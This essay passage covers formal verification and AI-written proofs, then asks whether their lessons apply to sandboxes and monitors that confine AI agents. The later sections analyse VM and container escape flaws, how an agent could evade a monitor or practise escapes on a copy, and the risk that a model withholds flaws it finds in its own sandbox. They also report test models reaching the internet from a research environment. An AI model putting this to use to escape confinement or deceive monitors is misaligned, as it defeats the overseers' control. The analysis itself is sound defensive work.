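Because one specification was incomplete, the proof didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. One tool could report a successful proof after someone interrupted the checking. The researchers then built a testing toolkit aimed at these weak points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

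AI search found a similar pattern in 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A later version replaces the fixed limit with one the caller chooses.

In April, the author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified, and had it search the rest. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with sanitizers and static analysers alongside. In more than 105 million executions, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two flaws in code that the proofs didn't cover:

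- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, had a buffer overflow. When a program asked for memory, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and for a very large request the total wrapped around to a small number. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files could crash because it trusted a size stated in the file. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

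The clean result for the verified code needs careful interpretation, because nineteen hours of fuzzing is a short test and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, whether or not it has been proved correct. The theorem that decompression recovers the original data covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker would supply a file made some other way, and the theorem doesn't rule out lean-zip mishandling it.

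The word "verified" can also suggest a wider guarantee than the proof gives. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. In October 2025 its makers announced the formal verification of "all of the core RV-64 chips", which are components of the system. The proofs established security properties for only certain parts, and in May 2026 *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discussed a bug in the system. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and is optimistic about some and pessimistic about others.

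### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

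The libraries were all in OSS-Fuzz, so they already had harnesses. Claude turned 239 of these harnesses into specifications. Under each specification, the compiled program must finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, whose small checking program then accepted or rejected them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML library. These bugs came to light because nobody can prove that a program never crashes if some input crashes it.

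The guarantees depend on a simplified model of a computer, in which each program has a fixed amount of memory, runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, and includes all the library code it needs in one file. The proofs don't cover errors between threads, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. Most servers and PCs don't use RISC-V, so their users run a different compiled version from the one Claude checked.

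Such a proof would have caught only some of the earlier flaws. A video frame with enough slices to trigger the FFmpeg flaw could take up about 655,000 bytes, far less than 64 MB, so a proof for a harness that decodes H.264 video would have failed until somebody fixed the flaw. Such proofs would have missed the libxml2 flaw, which needs more than 2 gigabytes of input, and the dav1d overflow, which needs several threads. They would also have missed the NSS overflow, because no harness passed a decoded signature to the code that verified it.

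The 123 libraries also include only the successes. Anthropic is publishing specifications for other targets that Claude couldn't prove, but EconoTimes doesn't report how many there were. OSS-Fuzz had 1,320 projects in August 2025, and 123 is about 9 percent of that number.

A Google DeepMind project verified parts of the library behind the Signal messaging app in its compiled form (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). It proved properties that depend on what the software is for, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without help. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor.

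### What memory-safe languages guarantee

Programmers can get part of this protection without writing proofs. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects some dangerous code and adds checks to the rest. If a program tries to write to slot 10 of the ten-slot buffer, it stops before the write happens. The guarantee covers every input and every program in the language, with no limit on the number of threads or the size of a file.

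Rust's protection also covers only one class of flaw. A version of FFmpeg in Rust could still have treated a missing neighbour as a real one, but it would have stopped instead of writing outside its memory. For a server or an operating system, stopping can itself be a vulnerability. OpenBSD's TCP flaw only crashed the machine, even in C. Rust would have required the programmer to specify what should happen when the list was empty, but a programmer who thought this was impossible might well have made the program stop.

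Rust's guarantee doesn't extend to "unsafe" code, which low-level software often needs to control hardware or call libraries written in C. For example, Carlini and colleagues reported a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

Google's experience with its Android phone system suggests that the exemption does limited harm. In November 2025, Google estimated that Android's C and C++ code had contained about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. It had found only one in roughly five million lines of Rust. That vulnerability was in unsafe code, and Google fixed it before release. The Rust code was newer, so some of its flaws may not have been found yet, but that is unlikely to explain a rate several thousand times lower.

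Old software gains Rust's memory safety only if somebody rewrites it, and a rewrite can introduce new mistakes. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, used language models to rewrite in safe Rust the part of Linux that reads descriptions sent by USB cameras. The original code had two memory errors of the same class, with CVE numbers from 2008 and 2024, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones. The company compared the new code's behaviour with the original's and then verified it. Rust's runtime checks stop a program when it attempts a bad memory access, and the proof adds to them because it can show that the program never attempts one.

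### Could proofs replace testing?

Some researchers want proofs to replace much of testing and review. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that writing proofs suits language models because a checker rejects any proof that contains an invented step. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and suggests that proofs that take little effort to produce could end the race to patch each new vulnerability. Galois sells formal verification, so it would gain from such a change.

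In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and using it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument now that AI both speeds up proofs and writes code that people don't fully understand. Reliable proof checkers largely answer the objection, since nobody has to read Claude's 180 million lines. But a checker can't establish whether a specification is the right one, so people still need to read and discuss specifications.

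Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to specifications, though he thinks writing one is much easier than writing the proof by hand. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, are more worried, because an AI can write a specification that looks right but means something else. In one test they describe, a tool had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool's version required *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. In logic, an if-then statement is true when its condition can never be met, so an AI could prove the tool's version.

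In one test, Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps groups of servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the published description of Raft, the algorithm that Etcd uses. The formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same set of tests, leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real program. Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only partly, since AI judges in another study missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

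However, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming tasks. A stricter automatic comparison with reference specifications accepted 81.3 percent, but it used only the correct portion of the benchmark, which implies that some of the reference specifications were wrong. The tasks also come with a clear statement of what each function should do. Old software often doesn't, so somebody has to work out its purpose from the code and how people use it.

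Even a weak specification can help find bugs, because writing a proof forces people and models to state their assumptions. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, says its proof work found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company is describing its own work, but the claim fits the flaws found in seL4 and the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

Testing is also one of the few ways to check a specification. As part of the October work, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python language, with a proof that it followed a formal description of how Python's standard interpreter behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both Claude's interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs and differed for about 850, all in known special cases. The proof alone couldn't have revealed these differences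 if the description contained the same mistake as Claude's interpreter.

AI-written proofs are therefore most likely to replace fuzzing for crashes and memory errors, where one short specification works for almost any program. They will help less with bugs like a login page that accepts the wrong password, because somebody first has to specify who should be able to log in. For Signal, people already have to trust three times as many lines as there are in seL4's C code. Other projects can reuse the processor model, but each will need its own specifications, which reviewers can misread just as they misread code.

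## Whether the lesson carries over to sandboxes and monitors for AI systems

AI models increasingly write and run programs without a person approving each step. Developers usually confine such a model in a sandbox, which keeps it from affecting the rest of the system. Many also use a monitor, often a second AI model, that watches the first one's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. Neither safeguard is usually mathematically proven to work, so people trust them largely because they have worked so far.

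A sandbox is ordinary software and can have the same kinds of flaws as OpenBSD or FFmpeg, but a monitor evaluates behaviour, so it fails in other ways.

### How a sandbox confines a program

Containers are a common type of sandbox. The operating system's kernel runs the confined program alongside everything else on the machine, but hides most files and other programs from it. The program still sends its requests directly to that kernel, so a kernel flaw may let the program escape.

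A virtual machine puts more software between the confined program and the real machine (the host). The program gets its own kernel, the guest kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. To save a file, the guest kernel leaves a request in memory, and a program on the host reads the request and writes the data. This host program is called a virtual machine monitor, but it doesn't judge behaviour as a monitor for an AI system does. On Linux hosts it usually relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets a processor run guests.

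Vercel (2026), a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for AI agents, describes running each customer's code in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine monitor is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed in Rust. Vercel treats the virtual machine as the real security boundary and the container as a convenience. It assumes that the code inside is hostile and already controls the guest kernel.

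### The case against trusting a clean record

Kernels, virtual machine monitors and browsers get the same fuzzing and code review as other important software, and Linux has a dedicated fuzzer, Syzkaller. AI search has still found old flaws in several kernels after years of such checking. A sandbox with no known escapes may therefore contain flaws that the earlier methods couldn't detect. Its record is weak evidence that it can confine an AI model able to search for flaws itself, because the past searches were mostly by fuzzers and people.

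In the earlier calculation, nearly all the risk left after twenty years with no flaws found came from flaws that only a different method could find, and a capable model uses a different method.

The most direct evidence comes from Carlini and colleagues, who report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in a production virtual machine monitor. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but the error was in one of the unsafe operations that a virtual machine monitor needs to control hardware. It let a hostile guest write outside the intended area of a host program's memory.

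Mythos Preview could not turn this flaw into a working escape. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use it to disrupt the host and might conceivably combine it with other flaws. Disruption is a serious problem for a cloud company with many customers on one machine, but it matters less to someone trying to contain a model, because a crash of the virtual machine monitor also stops the guest.

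Carlini and colleagues didn't name the program, but on the same day AWS announced what is probably the same flaw, in Firecracker, in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). The flaw closely fits their description, and AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting it. It first appeared in version 1.13.0, a fairly recent release, so this is a case of AI finding a sandbox flaw, but not one that had survived for decades.

Some sandboxes have had flaws for many years. In July 2026, researchers disclosed one called Januscape that had been in KVM for 16 years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026). The university knew of no attacks that used it. Arnold (2026) says in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that a published demonstration crashed the host from inside a guest. Calif also lists a 20-year-old Linux flaw that let a program escape from a container.

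AI search has found other ways out of virtual machines. Calif's AI audit of the FreeBSD operating system in May 2026 turned up 15 kernel bugs, one of which allowed an escape from FreeBSD's virtual machine monitor, bhyve. OpenAI's agents found another such flaw in the QEMU emulator during their Linux search.

The argument is best supported for containers, because they depend directly on the host's kernel and AI has found many old flaws in the Linux kernel. For virtual machines, it relies more on inference from separate cases, because the Firecracker flaw was new and the notices about Januscape cover its age and effects, not AI search. That inference is still reasonable, since KVM is part of the same kernel and its developers check it with the same methods.

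### Small interfaces

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that a confined program can reach only a small part of the software around it. A flaw in code the program can't reach doesn't help it escape. Operators can shrink the reachable part further by switching off features they don't need.

Good evidence supports this reply. The Firecracker flaw was in an optional method of connecting simulated devices, and it did not affect Firecracker's default method or any of AWS's own services. Januscape affected only nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own, on Intel and AMD processors. In OpenAI's Linux study, only 21 of the 948 flaws gave full control of a hardened system.

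Small interfaces have drawbacks, however. AWS warns that operators who return to Firecracker's default may get slower data transfer. Agents also need some features to be useful, and every feature adds code that the guest can reach. A small enough kernel can be proved to keep programs apart, as seL4 has been, but Firecracker depends on Linux, which is thousands of times larger.

### Several layers of defence

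Another reply is that an escape usually requires more than one flaw. If a model has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of three independent layers, its chance of getting through all three is 0.1 percent.

The results from Linux partly support this. Mythos Preview found many flaws there that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans of the code, it hadn't exploited any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. But when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. A model in a container is in a similar position to an ordinary user, because it can already run programs on the kernel.

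Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that create a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious. They expect the tedious kind to become much weaker, because a model can work through many dull steps quickly. Their Linux results fit this prediction.

Layers may also depend on the same software. If the software that all three layers rely on has a 1 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance of an escape rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. A fourth layer that relied on the same software would hardly reduce it.

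Vercel's sandboxes had a flaw of this kind. In August 2026 the company offered up to $1 million in rewards for breaking out of them. On 3 October its chief executive confirmed that a participant had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Firerun points out that Firecracker relies on KVM, so the flaw lay beneath the isolation Vercel was selling. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let a guest read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

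Extra layers also add flaws. Firecracker comes with a "jailer", which restricts the virtual machine monitor in case a guest takes it over. OSV's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could let someone who already had an account on the host overwrite files there. A guest alone couldn't have used the flaw. On balance, the jailer probably made escapes harder.

The evidence for layers is mixed, since they stopped some attacks by a strong model but not others. An operator can't multiply the layers' failure rates without knowing what the layers share.

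### Cutting off the network

A model with no network connection can do much less damage if it escapes from its virtual machine, because it can't send data to anyone or reach other companies' computers. This protection is a useful addition to the other layers because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw in the kernel.

Sandboxing an AI agent works only if the separation is complete. Vercel warns that an agent doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked a single network path. Vercel therefore runs its firewall on the host, where code inside the virtual machine can't change it. The firewall checks each outgoing connection against a list of permitted destinations. It can also add passwords and other credentials as a request leaves, so the agent never holds them.

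In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the internet from its research environment. The case is evidence that a restricted network may not be a closed one. Full disconnection remains a strong protection in principle, and this case doesn't count against it. But many agents have to download software or look things up, so their operators can restrict network access but not remove it.

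### Source code and free attempts

In the AI searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, the model had the full source code and could run the program as many times as needed, with no penalty for failed attempts. A confined model might have none of these advantages.

A model's lack of access to source code is probably weak protection. Linux, KVM, Firecracker and QEMU are all open source, so a model may have learned a good deal about them in training. Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview reconstruct approximate source code from compiled programs, and it then found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. People supplied the compiled programs in those tests, so a model that can't obtain a copy of the software around it would have a harder task.

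The limit on attempts is more plausible. A failed attempt on a real sandbox can crash the virtual machine, which ends the model's run and leaves a record for the operator. An operator who noticed the first few crashes would presumably stop the search before it reached the scale of the thousand runs on OpenBSD.

A test by Vercel gives some reason for caution. The company's chief technology officer had an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with its safeguards removed, try to escape from a Vercel sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it studied the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer. A model that can practise on a copy can make some failed attempts without consequences, limited by its time and computing power.

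Vercel sells the sandbox and describes the test in two sentences, without naming the model or saying how long the test ran. The model's failure to escape is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox is sound. Less than two months later, Vercel confirmed the KVM flaw, so the sandbox very likely already had a serious flaw that the model didn't find.

### Searching first

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and an AI developer has its newest model before anyone else does. The developer can use that model to search the sandbox's code for bugs, then fix them before relying on the sandbox. Vercel makes a similar argument for testing its own boundaries before an attacker does.

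Published cases support this reply. AWS had a fixed version of Firecracker ready when it announced the flaw that Anthropic had reported. Vercel received the KVM flaw through its reward programme and paid a reported $50,000 for it, the programme's maximum for a single report.

Finding flaws is easier than getting them fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to the company's public record. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or about 94 percent. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to the developers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. It had reported another 3,225 without outside review.

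A sandbox operator has a smaller problem because it needs fixes for only a few components and can prioritize them. But it may not control those components. Vercel could patch KVM on its own hosts, while every other company running the same kernel had to learn of the flaw and install the fix itself.

The defender's search for flaws also has to be as good as the attacker's. Opus 4.6 could search a sandbox and still miss many flaws that Mythos Preview could find, as their results on OSS-Fuzz projects suggest. The two models differed even more in producing working attacks. From the same set of known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Those attacks ran against a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, so the results don't measure the ability to escape one. But the gap between the models makes Mythos Preview's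 failure to exploit the virtual machine monitor less reassuring, because a later model might succeed.

A developer could avoid this gap by having the newest model do the search. But the model would need a sandbox while it searched, before anyone had fixed the flaws. A developer that doubts the model's honesty also can't be sure the model will report everything it finds. Nobody has published evidence in these cases that a model withheld a flaw in its own sandbox, so for now this is only a possible weakness of the approach.

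### How a monitoring error differs from a software flaw

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code, so a video with 65,536 slices in one frame will cause the bad write every time, and anyone with the file can confirm it. Correcting the comparison removes the flaw.

A monitor can misclassify a particular case. For example, it might classify an agent's deletion of files as routine tidying when it was sabotage. A monitor built on a language model may classify the same record differently the next time. Such errors usually don't come from a faulty line of code that developers can correct. Developers can retrain the monitor or give it better instructions, but the change may also affect cases it used to classify correctly.

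Misses are also harder to notice. AddressSanitizer stops a program at the first bad write, while a monitor that misses sabotage lets the agent continue and logs the action as approved. If a monitor flags nothing for a year, the agent may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed all of its misconduct. A fuzzing run without crashes is ambiguous in the same way, because a login page that accepts any password doesn't crash.

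To recognize that a monitor has missed something, someone has to know what the right judgement was, and no complete specification defines that. No definition of misconduct can be as precise as the rule that a function may write only to slots 0 to 9, because the same action may be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for and what the agent knew. A proof could establish that the system sends every action to the monitor, but not that the monitor's judgements are right.

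A single usable flaw in a sandbox can be enough for an agent to escape, but a monitor can be useful despite making many mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 70 percent of misconduct, and an agent misbehaves five times. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it catches the agent at least once is 1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 99.8 percent. One catch may be enough for people to investigate and stop the agent.

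### What a measured error rate covers

Developers can test a monitor on cases whose right answers they know. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen examples of misconduct, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such cases. A monitor that missed 1 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching all 300.

People testing a monitor also have to measure how often it flags harmless behaviour. Most monitors have adjustable strictness, and stricter settings usually raise more false alarms. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes a million actions, 100 of which are misconduct.

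| Setting | Misconduct caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9 percent |
| Medium | 90 | 1,000 | 8 percent |
| Lenient | 70 | 100 | 41 percent |

Even in the medium setting, where the monitor flags only one harmless action in a thousand, more than nine out of ten alarms are false. People checking the alarms may start to ignore them, as Coverity's customers did when too many of its warnings were wrong.

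Researchers have also measured similar error rates in static analysers. Old software flaws are relevant to monitors because of how testers choose their cases. The 1 percent limit applies only to cases like the 300 in the test. If testers had decoded five million randomly chosen ordinary videos with FFmpeg and seen no failures, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than one such video in 1.6 million would make it fail. That estimate would have been correct but irrelevant to an attacker, who could build a video unlike any of them.

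Two monitors that each miss 10 of 1,000 test cases can have very different weaknesses. One might have a 1 percent chance of missing any case, while the other always catches 990 kinds of misconduct and always misses the other ten. If an agent misbehaves without regard to the monitor, both will miss about 1 percent of its misconduct. If the agent chooses its behaviour to avoid detection, the first monitor will still miss about 1 percent, but the second could miss everything. Testers can partly tell the two apart by repeating the missed cases and trying variations on them.

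A second monitor, like an extra sandbox layer, helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. In Echo's comparison, models from different companies found mostly different software flaws, which is a mildly hopeful sign for using different models as monitors. But finding bugs is a different task from monitoring, so the result may not carry over.

It is unclear how easily a model could choose cases that defeat its monitor. Unlike a fuzzer, which can fail a billion times without consequences, an agent may set off an alarm the first time it fails. It may also never learn which of its actions the monitor flagged. It is therefore reasonable to expect monitors to do better than their worst case, but a good average on ordinary misconduct isn't evidence that they will.

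Testers can get more relevant evidence by trying to defeat the monitor. A successful attempt reveals a weakness, but how much a failed one shows depends on the testers' skill, time and access, as with a security audit that finds nothing. Outside testers found gaps in one AI developer's monitoring, and the developer has since extended it.

A monitor also can't catch anything where nobody has switched it on, just as a fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident concludes that safeguards the company uses in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, extending those safeguards to research systems might have helped more than making them more accurate. But OpenAI already knew about the case when it reached this conclusion, so the conclusion may be too favourable, like the first report that fuzzing could find the libwebp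 flaw. The company's plan includes wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning, stricter confinement and regular automated security tests.
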